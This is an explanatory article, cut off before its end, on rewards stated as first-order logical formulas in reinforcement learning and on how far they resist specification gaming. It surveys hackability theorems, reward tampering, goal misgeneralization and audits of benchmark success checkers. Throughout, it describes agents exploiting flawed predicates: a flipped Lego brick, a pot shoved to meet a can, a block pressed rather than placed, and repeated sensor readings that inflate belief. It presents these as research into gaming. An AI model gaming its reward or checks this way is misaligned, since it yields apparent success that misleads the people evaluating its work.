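# Rewards stated as logical relations between objects, and how far they resist specification gaming

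## What a relational reward is and what counts as gaming it

A relational reward is a reward for a learning agent that depends on whether a logical formula about objects is true, such as "the red block is on the blue block" or "every door is closed." More commonly, engineers use a score that they tune by hand, such as the height of the red block above the table. Relational rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, and are written in the notation of first-order logic. Agents often collect a reward without doing what its designer wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. Relational rewards matter for AI safety because they state the desired outcome directly, which at first sight makes them look harder to game.

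At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *discounted return*, the sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return.

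### From a scene to a reward

Suppose a robot arm is at a table with a red block, a blue block and perhaps others. The blocks are *entities*, the objects that the logic can name. A *predicate* is a named property of entities or relation between them, such as clear(x) for "nothing is on top of x" or on(x, y) for "x rests on y". Replacing the letters with names gives a *ground atom*, a statement that is true or false at a given moment. The arm's task is to make the ground atom on(red, blue) true, where "red" and "blue" name the two blocks. Formulas join atoms with "and", "or", "not" and "if, then". They can also contain *quantifiers*. For example, ∃x on(x, blue) means that something is on the blue block, and ∀x clear(x) means that every entity has nothing on top of it.

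An engineer could instead reward this task with a numeric score, such as the negative of the distance between the underside of the red block and the top of the blue one. This score rises smoothly as the distance shrinks, which helps learning, but it doesn't measure whether the blocks are stacked, and a robot can exploit that kind of mismatch. For example, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an arm that earned a height score by flipping a Lego block over instead of stacking it.

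A propositional reward comes closer to the goal. It has one symbol for each fact, such as red_on_blue, and the symbol has no internal structure. Ten blocks need 90 symbols for "on" alone (ten choices of upper block times nine of lower block). "Some block is on the blue one" becomes nine symbols joined by "or", and someone has to add a tenth when another block is added. In a relational reward, the variable x ranges over the entities present, so ∃x on(x, blue) needs no edit.

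The idea dates back to *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2001), in which Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens trained an agent in the blocks world, a simulated table of blocks that planning researchers use as a test bed. The agent did not know in advance what its actions would do, and it earned reward for reaching goals such as on(a, b). The advantages they reported were that a relational learner could abstract from the particular goal and reuse earlier learning in more complex situations. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) explains that the policy in this line of work is a set of logical rules with variables, so a rule about stacking applies to any blocks that fit it.

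Recent work still uses much the same set-up. In a three-block example from *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each move inserts and deletes "on" atoms, and the reward is 99 when the blocks stand in ascending order and −1 otherwise. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2026) represents both states and goals as sets of atoms. When an attempt fails, its method relabels the attempt as a success at an easier goal that the agent did reach, and can replace the named objects in that goal with variables. That lets the agent learn on large problems where random exploration would never reach the original goal.

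In the blocks world, the simulator stores a list of true atoms. The atom on(a, b) is on the list exactly when block a is on block b, so the agent cannot make the atom true while the block is somewhere else. A physical arm has only camera images and joint angles, and code or a trained network, called the *labelling function*, must turn these into ground atoms before any formula can apply.

A relational reward for the arm passes through four stages. The labelling function turns the scene into facts, such as on(red, blue) being true and clear(blue) being false. A formula then combines the facts into one true-or-false result, in this case whether on(red, blue) holds. Next, a conversion rule turns that result into a number, perhaps 1 for true and 0 for false, or a graded value for "nearly". Finally, a learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the expected sum of those numbers. Each stage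 can go wrong. The labelling function may count a block as on its neighbour when it only leans against it. The formula may leave out a condition that its author assumed, such as not sweeping the other blocks onto the floor. A graded conversion may give high reward for hovering near the goal indefinitely. The learning algorithm may reinforce behaviour that happened to earn reward in training but fails elsewhere.

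### Gaming, tampering and learning the wrong goal

Krakovna, Uesato and their co-authors at DeepMind define specification gaming as behaviour "that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many papers call this reward hacking. Two related failures differ from it in that a better formula would do little to prevent either.

In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds influence over the people whose feedback trains a learned reward. A robot arm that overwrites the stored reward value is tampering. If it instead jams the red block against the side of the blue one, at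 an angle where the code outputs on(red, blue), it is gaming the specification, because the code runs exactly as its author wrote it.

The boundary between tampering and specification gaming is not sharp. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering if the state recorded its effects. With relational rewards, the hard cases involve the labelling function. Suppose the arm parks its gripper where it hides the gap between two blocks from the camera. This changes the function's input, but the case is best classed as specification gaming, because the camera and the code both work as built and the designer wrongly assumed that no visible gap meant no gap.

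The other related failure is goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term in *Goal Misgeneralization* for a system that competently pursues an undesired goal despite a correct specification, because that goal led to good performance in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game agent that received reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which was nearly equivalent in training. In the block example, the same failure would be an arm that always trained with the blue block on the left and learned to put the red block on whatever is leftmost.

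Authors disagree about how to distinguish gaming from misgeneralization. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes gaming to an incorrect specification and misgeneralization to an underspecified one, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists underspecification as a frequent cause of misspecified goals. A more practical test is whether the agent is rewarded while failing at the task, in which case it is gaming its specification. The coin agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, so its reward was sound and the fault was in what it learned.

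### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues turned the informal idea into a definition. They compare two reward functions in one environment: the *true* reward, which captures what the designer wants, and the *proxy*, on which the agent trains. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected discounted return of a policy π. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi),$$

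so that some change of policy improves the proxy and makes the true outcome worse. Ties do no harm. A pair stays unhackable if one reward separates two policies that the other ranks equal.

The definition applies wherever the proxy's numbers come from, including a logical formula. Suppose the designer wants a stack that stands by itself, and the arm makes a single choice, then receives 1 if the labelling function outputs on(red, blue) and 0 otherwise. The arm can *wait*, *place* or *press*. Placing means setting the red block on the blue one and letting go, which works 60% of the time and otherwise drops the block on the table. Pressing means holding the red block against the top of the blue one and never letting go, which the labelling function accepts 90% of the time because it checks only contact and height.

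| Policy | Return from the formula (proxy) | Return the designer intended (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Press | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Switching from placing to pressing raises the proxy return from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0. This makes the pair of rewards hackable, even though on(red, blue) is the formula most people would write for the task.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the same structure in language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward is the 0-or-1 output of an automatic checker. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and divide the responses it accepts into correct responses and accepted errors. The proxy return is the total acceptance rate, which counts both equally. An arm that places half the time and presses half the time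 gets a 1 in 75% of its attempts, and 60% of those are accepted errors. Training can raise acceptance while lowering correctness whenever the shift towards errors removes more correct responses than the rise in acceptance adds. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the errors from the training record alone, since the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Someone therefore has to check the table to detect the arm's errors.

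The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if the two rank all policies in the same order. This leaves little room to make the pair unhackable by repairing the labelling function.

The reason is that return is linear in *visit counts*. The visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and

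$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

Each policy is a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Policies with equal return lie on a flat slice perpendicular to that direction. If two rewards have different slices through the same point, the slices cross, and between them lies a wedge where one return is higher than at the point and the other is lower. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space, because any probability can change by a small amount, so some of them always lie in the wedge. The wedge disappears only if the slices coincide. The two rewards then either agree on every comparison between policies or disagree on every one, and a pair that always disagrees is hackable by definition.

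Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) reach the result differently in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. At any policy, each return rises fastest when the policy changes in a particular direction. Unless that direction is the same for both returns, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

The block example shows how demanding this is. Suppose an engineer improves the labelling function until it accepts pressing only 1% of the time. The proxy returns are now 0.6, 0.01 and 0, and no two rows of the table conflict. But switching from a policy that places with probability 0.01 and otherwise waits to one that always presses raises the proxy return from 0.006 to 0.01 and lowers the true return from 0.006 to 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem also holds when the policies are limited to those close to the best proxy return, or to nearly deterministic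 ones. In the example, an arm that places 90% of the time and waits 10% gains 0.0004 of proxy return and loses 0.0006 of true return if it changes to placing 89.9% of the time and pressing 10.1%.

Restricting the set of policies avoids this problem. For a finite set, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, Skalse and colleagues show that every reward has a non-trivial partner that ranks policies differently and is still unhackable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the theorem had omitted a necessary condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, so the set must contain at least three. Place, press and wait meet this condition with the improved labelling function and no mixing.

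Even there, a proxy cannot leave out much. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, and lower on the true reward. Roughly, the omitted conditions taken together must matter less than any single condition that the reward includes. The formula on(red, blue) omits nearly everything about the table, the arm and the people nearby. If the true reward includes these things, even a perfect labelling function does not make the formula safe to optimise without limit.

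The theorem covers finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A formula about the order of events, such as "open the drawer, then close it", is not covered unless the state includes a memory of past events. Reward machines add this memory.

Skalse and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a forecast. They call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts reversals of any size, including ones that training is unlikely ever to reach. With the improved labelling function, an arm that maximises its proxy return places the block every time, which is what the designer wanted. A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), reflects this result. It takes a reference policy under which proxy and true reward correlate, and calls the proxy hackable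 if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. An arm that places half the time and waits half the time, for a true return of 0.3, can serve as the reference. The labelling function that accepts pressing 90% of the time is then hackable, because the policy that maximises its proxy return has a true return of 0. The improved function is not hackable by this definition, since maximising its proxy return gives a true return of 0.6.

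### Three answers

The theorem shows that a reward can be gamed even if it is stated in logic. The remaining question is how strongly such rewards resist gaming, and three views on this are worth testing.

The most favourable hypothesis is that relational rewards reduce gaming because a logical formula specifies the outcome itself, which leaves the agent no intermediate quantity, such as height or distance, to inflate. If so, agents trained on formulas should game less than agents trained on numeric scores for the same task, under equally strong optimisation.

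A more modest view is that relational rewards make loopholes easier to find. People can read a formula, and programs can search for situations that satisfy it but its author would reject. There may be just as many loopholes, but a designer has a chance to close some before training starts.

Sceptics argue that relational rewards shift gaming from the formula to the definitions of its predicates. In the pressed-block example, the formula on(red, blue) was correct, but the arm got its reward by exploiting the code that defines "on".

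## Hand-written predicates and the cases where they were gamed

In a simulator, the code behind a predicate is often only a few lines of geometry. The simulator stores the exact position and orientation of every object. An engineer picks a *reference point* on each object, such as its centre of mass or the middle of its underside, and compares the two points against a *threshold*, the largest gap that still counts. Many definitions add a contact test, which reads from the physics engine whether two surfaces touch. With $u_x$ for the middle of x's underside and $t_y$ for the middle of y's top face, a simple version of "on" is

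$$\text{on}(x,y) \iff \text{horizontal distance}(u_x,t_y)\le 2\text{ cm} \;\wedge\; |z(u_x)-z(t_y)|\le 0.5\text{ cm},$$

where z is height above the table and ∧ means "and". This test doesn't check whether y is holding x up. A gripper could hold x in exactly the same place.

### Household tasks written in logic

Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, introduced a benchmark of 100 household activities taken from a US government survey of how people spend their time. They define each activity by a starting condition and a goal, both in a logical language called BDDL (BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language), whose variables range over categories of objects. A goal of shelving every book could be written as

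$$\forall x\,\big(\text{book}(x)\rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{shelf}(y)\wedge \text{OnTopOf}(x,y))\big).$$

As the robot works, the simulator translates the scene into ground atoms and checks them against the goal. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such a goal accepts every solution with the right meaning, whereas older benchmarks accepted only a few arrangements. That is true only if the simulator's atoms have the right meaning. *iGibson 2.0* (2021), the paper on the simulator they used, lists the tests it uses to produce them. For each test, the last column below gives a case that passes as written but that most people would reject or at least hesitate to accept.

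| Atom | What the code tests | A case that passes |
|---|---|---|
| OnTopOf(x, y) | A line straight down from x's centre of mass hits y, a line straight up does not, and x touches y | A gripper is still holding x against y |
| InsideOf(x, y) | Two perpendicular lines through x's centre of mass each hit y in both directions | A pencil pushed through the handle of a mug |
| NextTo(x, y) | A horizontal ray from x hits y, and the gap is below a limit proportional to the objects' average size | The robot moved y when the task was to move x |
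| Open(x) | At least one relevant joint is more than 5% of the way through its range | A fridge door that swings through 90° and is 5° ajar |
| not Dusty(x) | No more than half of the original dust remains | A shelf with half its dust |

Goals that negate these predicates inherit their tolerances. If a designer writes "every door is closed" as "no door is Open", the goal is met even when each of those 90° doors is 4° ajar.

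Some thresholds are little more than guesses. In *iGibson 2.0*, an object is Soaked once it has absorbed a single droplet. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), which expanded the benchmark to 1,000 activities, raised the default threshold to more than 50 liquid particles but did not change the tests for OnTopOf, InsideOf, NextTo and Open.

The simulator also has a stricter definition of "on top of", but uses it only to set up scenes. To place x on y at the start of an activity, it chooses an orientation in which x is stable, finds a flat, unobstructed patch of y large enough for x's base, and ensures that a surface fully supports x. It applies none of these conditions when it checks whether a robot has put x on y. A robot could therefore game the check with a placement that the setup procedure would not allow, even though the engineers had already worked out what a proper placement looks like.

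### The Lego experiment

The flipped Lego block that Krakovna and colleagues describe comes from a robotics experiment published in 2017. The researchers trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, because random movements almost never produce a stack.

The researchers therefore also rewarded intermediate steps. The arm received 0.125 when the point between its fingertips was inside a box around the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.0 when the bricks were stacked. They counted a brick at least 3 cm up as grasped, reasoning that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it. With these three rewards, learning stalled at grasping. The arm learned the whole task once the researchers added graded rewards, which rose as the fingers approached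 the brick and then as the held brick approached its place on the stack.

They reported three unexpected failures from the design of these rewards:

- The arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible.
- The arm held on to the brick and did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.
- The arm flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward, because the code measured height at the wrong point on the brick.

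Only the flipped brick involved an error in a predicate, because "grasped" evaluated to true when nothing was holding the brick. When the arm would not let go, every predicate was evaluated correctly, and the fault was in how the rewards were combined. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) avoids this particular fault by giving a reward of 0.2 at the moment a grasp succeeds and 1 for a successful placement, so the arm gets no further reward for continuing to hold the object.

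The unsuitable grasp is harder to classify. The brick was in the gripper, which suggests that the error lay in how the predicates were combined, since the reward for grasping did not depend on whether the brick could still be stacked. One could instead treat the predicate as wrong and redefine "grasped" as "grasped so that the brick can be stacked". But the meaning of "grasped" would then depend on the arm's next task, and the predicate would lose much of the appeal of being reusable.

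Krakovna and colleagues described the reward as if it were proportional to the height of the brick's underside. One of them later clarified in a comment that the arm received a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm. The arm therefore gamed a yes-or-no condition, which makes the case relevant to relational rewards. It is at least as much a warning about predicates as about numeric scores, though it is usually cited for the latter.

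### The flipped brick in coordinates

Take a brick 6 cm long, 4 cm wide and 4 cm high, and put the origin on the table directly below its centre. When the brick lies normally, its centre is at (0, 0, 2) and the middle of its underside is at (0, 0, 0). Turning it upside down brings the centre back to (0, 0, 2) but puts the middle of the underside at (0, 0, 4). The definition

$$\text{grasped}(x)\iff z(p_x)\ge 3\text{ cm}$$

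therefore gives different answers for different choices of the reference point $p_x$.

| Position of the brick | Middle of the underside | Centre | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, on the table | 0 cm, rejected | 2 cm, rejected | 0 cm, rejected |
| Upside down, on the table | 4 cm, **accepted** | 2 cm, rejected | 0 cm, rejected |
| Standing on its short end | 3 cm, **accepted** | 3 cm, **accepted** | 0 cm, rejected |
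| On another brick, gripper gone | 4 cm, **accepted** | 6 cm, **accepted** | 4 cm, **accepted** |
| In the gripper, 3 cm up | 3 cm, accepted | 5 cm, accepted | 3 cm, accepted |

The entries in bold are mistakes. Measuring height at the brick's centre fixes the error with the flipped brick, but the arm can then pass the test by tipping the brick onto its end. Using the lowest point fixes both errors, but the test still counts a brick as grasped when it is lying on top of another one. No choice of point fixes this, because grasping depends on forces and the test only measures height.

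*iGibson 2.0* comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "grasped". When a person controls the simulated hand in virtual reality, an object counts as grasped only if it lies between the fingertips and the thumb or palm, it is the nearest such object to the palm, and the hand is touching it and applying force to it. A flipped brick on the table would not count as grasped, but a brick held in a way that makes stacking impossible would.

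The same flip can satisfy a version of "on" that compares only heights. If the blue brick lies end to end with the upside-down red one, the middle of the blue top face is at (6, 0, 4) and the middle of the red underside is at (0, 0, 4). The heights match, so the test counts two bricks side by side on the table as a stack. The definition at the start of this section rejects them because the points are 6 cm apart horizontally, and OnTopOf rejects them because the line down from the red brick hits only the table.

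If the arm sets the upside-down red brick on top of the blue one, the red brick's underside is at a height of 8 cm, 4 cm above the blue brick's top face. The red brick then counts as "on" the blue one under OnTopOf, but not under the definition based on the underside. The underside definition is correct for Lego, because the studs have to point up. Measuring from the underside therefore works for "on", where orientation matters, but for "grasped" it makes turning the brick look like lifting it.

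The 2017 researchers also trained the arm without the intermediate predicates. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful stacking sequence, so the arm was often close to finishing. With these starts, the plain reward for stacked bricks was enough, and every training run produced a robust policy within a million simulated steps. All three reported failures came from the rewards for intermediate steps, not from the goal relation, which gives some support to the favourable view of relational rewards. The support is weak because the researchers did not measure how often each reward was gamed.

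### The right relation by the wrong means

Most of this evidence is anecdotal. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented, and noted that researchers mostly share such stories informally. An anecdote can show that a loophole exists, but not how often an agent will use it.

In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often policies gamed this kind of predicate. They used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One of their tasks, taken from the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 for two-armed robots, is to lift a can and place it beside a pot. The *success checker*, the code that decides whether the robot has completed the task, checks only whether the can ends up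 beside the pot. Because "beside" is a symmetric relation, moving the pot to the can also satisfies the checker. Some policies learned to shove the pot over to the can, which Deng and colleagues call a shove-cheat.

A success counted as a shove-cheat if the pot had moved at least 10 cm. Three learning methods were each trained five times. A standard method that compares several attempts at the same scene had shove-cheat rates from 0.7% to 7.0%, and a variant that also uses the policy's own uncertainty had rates from 0.6% to 20.0%. The paper's own method stayed between 0.6% and 1.3%. All fifteen runs used the same checker, so the loophole was always there, and how much a policy used it depended on the learning method and on chance.

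The method keeps the definition of "beside" and adds a bonus of up to 0.2 for attempts that avoid hard contact with objects other than the target. Since a success is worth 1, an attempt that succeeds by shoving the pot still scores higher than any failed attempt without shoving. Some incentive to shove therefore remains, although a clean placement now earns a higher reward.

In 25 trials per method on a physical robot, the variant shoved the pot five times, the standard method once and the new method never. Clean successes were rare, with two for the variant, four for the standard method and six for the new method, so these trials are weak evidence about which method is better at the task. They do show that part of the loophole was in the simulator's physics, since a hard knock sent the simulated pot much farther than the real one.

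A robot can also pass a checker by the wrong means without having been trained on it. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined methods that speed up a robot policy by approximating its computations. These methods add no skill, yet some of the accelerated policies scored higher than the original. In a task where the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin, one accelerated policy knocked the bottle off the table, and it rolled into the region that the checker counts as the bin. When the checker also required the gripper to have been above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, the accelerated policy's score dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original's stayed at 24%. The accelerated policy passed by accident, since it had not been trained to exploit the checker, but training with that checker as the reward would reinforce the behavior.

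The same audit found a fault in which the predicate checked the right relation on the wrong entity. Some tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, ask the robot to carry an object from one counter to another. The software sometimes assigned both names to the same counter, so the task counted as complete before the robot moved.

### Whether a better definition closes the hole

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence on how far writing better definitions can prevent cases like the flipped brick and the shoved pot. They audited the checkers of 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. A language model compared each checker's code with the task's instruction, suggested situations in which the two would conflict, and built them in the simulator. The audit confirmed 61 defects in 49 tasks. Of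 these defects, 40 made the checker accept a failure and 21 made it reject a success.

| Cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot lifts it |
| Indirect signal | 16 | An object counts as released when the gripper receives the command to open |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | The digit 8 fails after a half turn that leaves it looking the same |
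| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Momentary success | 3 | Three blocks count as stacked while they are toppling |

In one case, a robot passed the check while holding a computer mouse 21 cm above its stand. The checker required the mouse to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received the command to open, but it didn't measure height or contact. Contact tests can also be wrong: on a task that involves pressing a bell, the simulator reported a contact point across an air gap of up to 2 cm. When Song and colleagues corrected this, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, another's fell to zero, and a third's did not change.

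Their repairs were of the sort that the engineer's reply calls for. They measured whether the gripper was exerting force on an object instead of reading its last command, added conditions that the instruction implied, removed conditions that it did not, and required success to last for one second. A definition of "on" in that spirit would combine four conditions:

1. The blue block exerts a contact force on the red one.
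2. The red block is within 10° of upright.
3. The gripper exerts no force on the red block.
4. All of this stays true for one second.

This conjunction excludes a hovering block, which fails the contact condition, and an upside-down brick, which fails the orientation condition. It also excludes the pressed block from the previous section, because the gripper is still pushing on it, and a toppling stack, because it does not last the required second.

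The predicate is still true when a red block rests half on the blue one and half on a third block of the same height. It is also true for a stack that falls after two seconds and for a stack at the edge of the table. A designer can add a condition to rule out each of these cases, but only after thinking of it.

The agent can game situations that the code accepts but the designer would not, while situations that the designer would accept but the code rejects are successes that go unrewarded. Adding a condition can only shrink the set of situations the code accepts, so it may remove loopholes and cannot add any, but it may also leave more genuine successes unrewarded. Both effects appear in the audits. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to put a stapler on a mat. The original checker counted none of one policy's attempts as successes because the stapler was a few degrees off an angle that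 was not in the instruction. With that requirement removed, the policy succeeded in most attempts. In RoboDojo, nine of the twelve defects were rejections of valid work.

Song and colleagues rescored recordings of released policies with the repaired checkers. Success rates fell by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points across all 50 RoboTwin tasks and rose by 0.9 to 9.1 points on the defective RoboDojo tasks. The ranking of policies did not change on any of the three benchmarks. These loopholes therefore seem to have a modest effect overall when a checker only grades a policy, although the effect on a single task can be very large.

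Training is a harder test, because it searches for whatever the checker rewards. The repaired checkers still accepted 1,233 demonstrations by scripted experts, and Song and colleagues retested them on the situations that had exposed the 61 defects. These tests cover only known loopholes, and Song and colleagues did not train new policies against the repaired checkers, so nobody knows how many other loopholes a learning agent would find. Published error rates are little help. Song and colleagues cite an observation from *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, that researchers report a checker's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces.

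The four-part definition of "on" also depends on quantities that a simulator stores but a physical robot may be unable to measure. The 2017 Lego researchers noted that even locating the bricks on a real table would take extra instruments.

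## Predicates judged by trained networks

A physical robot usually has to judge from camera images whether one object is "on" another, so engineers train a network to do it. Designers can't read the network's definition of "on" as they could read a rule about centimetres, so they know it only through tests on sample images. The network can make random errors, like any noisy sensor. It can also learn the wrong meaning for a predicate and still pass every check made in training. Or it can err reliably in a few unusual states, which gives an agent trained on its output an incentive to reach those states.

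### Random errors and belief tracking

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, illustrate random error with a simulated robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. A reward machine tracks the robot's progress. This is a finite-state machine that takes in which facts hold at each step and outputs a reward. It starts in the state "no gold", moves to "has gold" when the robot digs in a gold square, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the depot. Reaching the depot ends the episode, with or without gold. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from cheaper ore, so it has to estimate which state the machine is in. One false positive is enough to ruin the attempt, because a robot that wrongly concludes it has gold walks to the depot and ends the episode without a reward.

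The simplest way to use an uncertain detector is thresholding, which treats every fact with a probability above 50% as true. Li and colleagues found that this worked while the errors were small and failed as soon as the probability for one square fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

A more careful method keeps a probability for each state of the machine, called a *belief*. If the detector gives a probability p that the latest dig produced gold, the method multiplies the probability of "no gold" by 1 − p. Five digs in a square that the detector rates at 30% raise the probability of "has gold" to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The correct figure is still 30%, because either every dig in that square yields gold or none does. Agents that used this update usually dug in the same square repeatedly. When Li and colleagues changed the update to account for the dependence between digs, the agents handled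 detector errors much better.

The same mistake can make an idle agent appear to be making progress. In another example from Li and colleagues, a cleaning robot waits outside a kitchen where each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. The update treats every step as a new chance that the dishes are clean, so the estimated probability reaches 98% after ten steps. Agents that relied on this update failed to learn the task. Li and colleagues had more success with a recurrent network that predicts the machine's state from the whole history. Agents using it did about as well as agents that were told the true state, but someone has to supply the true states to train the network.

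In the gold-mining simulation, only real gold earned the reward, so the agent gained nothing by digging repeatedly. The digging was a mistake rather than specification gaming. If the reward is calculated from the belief instead, the same digging can earn reward and would then be specification gaming.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, calculate it that way. Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the machine from noisy records by inductive logic programming, which a later section covers. Each fact has its own sensor with a fixed rate of missed detections and false alarms, and Bayes' rule converts a reading into a probability. In one of their examples, an agent moves around an office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. Because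 coffee is rare, a positive reading still means only a 65% chance of coffee:

$$\frac{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}+0.01\times\frac{106}{108}}\approx 0.65.$$

These probabilities update the belief over the machine's states, and the policy receives the belief along with its view of the environment. Write $b_t(\text{done})$ and $b_t(\text{failed})$ for the probabilities at step t that the task has succeeded or irrecoverably failed. Apart from an extra shaping term that speeds up learning, the reward is

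$$r_t=\big[b_{t+1}(\text{done})-b_t(\text{done})\big]-\big[b_{t+1}(\text{failed})-b_t(\text{failed})\big].$$

If both probabilities start near zero, the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode is the final value of $b(\text{done})-b(\text{failed})$, so the agent earns reward for making success look probable.

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks and on three tasks in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They set the sensor for the first required event to be right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. On five of the six tasks, Prob-IRM did about as well at every noise level as an agent with a correct, hand-written machine, though it usually took longer to learn. On the sixth, visiting four places in sequence, it did worse than that agent when the sensor was right 80% of the time. An earlier method that treats every reading as correct solved the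 office tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones.

With sensors at 80%, agents learned to visit three places in order, began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five, because each extra step makes an error-free record of a success rarer. Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated noise with simple classifiers they had trained on 1,000 episodes of random behaviour. The classifiers' average F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses and equal 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. With these classifiers, neither the learned machine nor the hand-written one led to optimal performance. This is arguably their most realistic test, because a classifier that misclassifies a square will do so again on the next visit.

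### Why the error rates do not hold under training

Prob-IRM assumes that the probability of a fact depends only on the reading of its own sensor, and not on where the agent is, how often it has been there or what it stands to gain. Parac and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem with this assumption. In their example, an agent at a coffee machine pushes against a wall, stays where it is and gets the same reading again. The probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. They report that this had little effect in their experiments.

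However, one of their results does show false evidence building up. With noise on all three sensors that mattered for the coffee task, the learned machine outperformed the correct hand-written one. In the hand-written machine, false alarms kept raising the probability of "done", which could end an episode too early. That probability happened to rise more slowly in the learned machine.

An agent can exploit even purely random errors by waiting for them. With the 99% coffee sensor, an agent that spends a full 500-step episode away from any coffee machine can expect about five false alarms, which are enough to put the probability of "has coffee" above 99%.

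Errors tied to particular states are worse than random ones because the agent can produce them at will. Suppose a network judges on(red, blue) correctly in 99% of stacked scenes and 99% of unstacked ones, and one test scene in ten is stacked. The probability that a positive reading comes from a real stack is then 0.099/(0.099 + 0.009), or 92%. Now suppose that every false positive comes from one arrangement, in which the red block stands behind the blue one and appears on camera to rest on top of it. A policy that always arranges the blocks this way gets a positive reading on every attempt without ever building a stack. The 92% figure is correct for the test scenes, but training has moved the agent to scenes where the probability of a real stack is zero.

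Prob-IRM has a safeguard that many real systems would lack. Parac and colleagues assume that a supervisor, perhaps a person, knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. The method uses this verdict to decide when to relearn the reward machine, but trains the policy on the belief-based reward. Where such a supervisor exists, rewarding the agent based on the verdict instead would close the loophole, but the signal would be sparser.

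### Wrong meanings that fit the training data

Developers can find a network's random errors by comparing its output with the right answers, but they often lack those answers for individual predicates. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) surveys systems in which a network turns an image into named facts, called concepts, and fixed logic derives a final answer from them. Developers usually train such systems on the final answers alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. The network can then learn a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong meaning for a concept that still produces correct answers.

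The main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The table shows what the network could output in each kind of scene.
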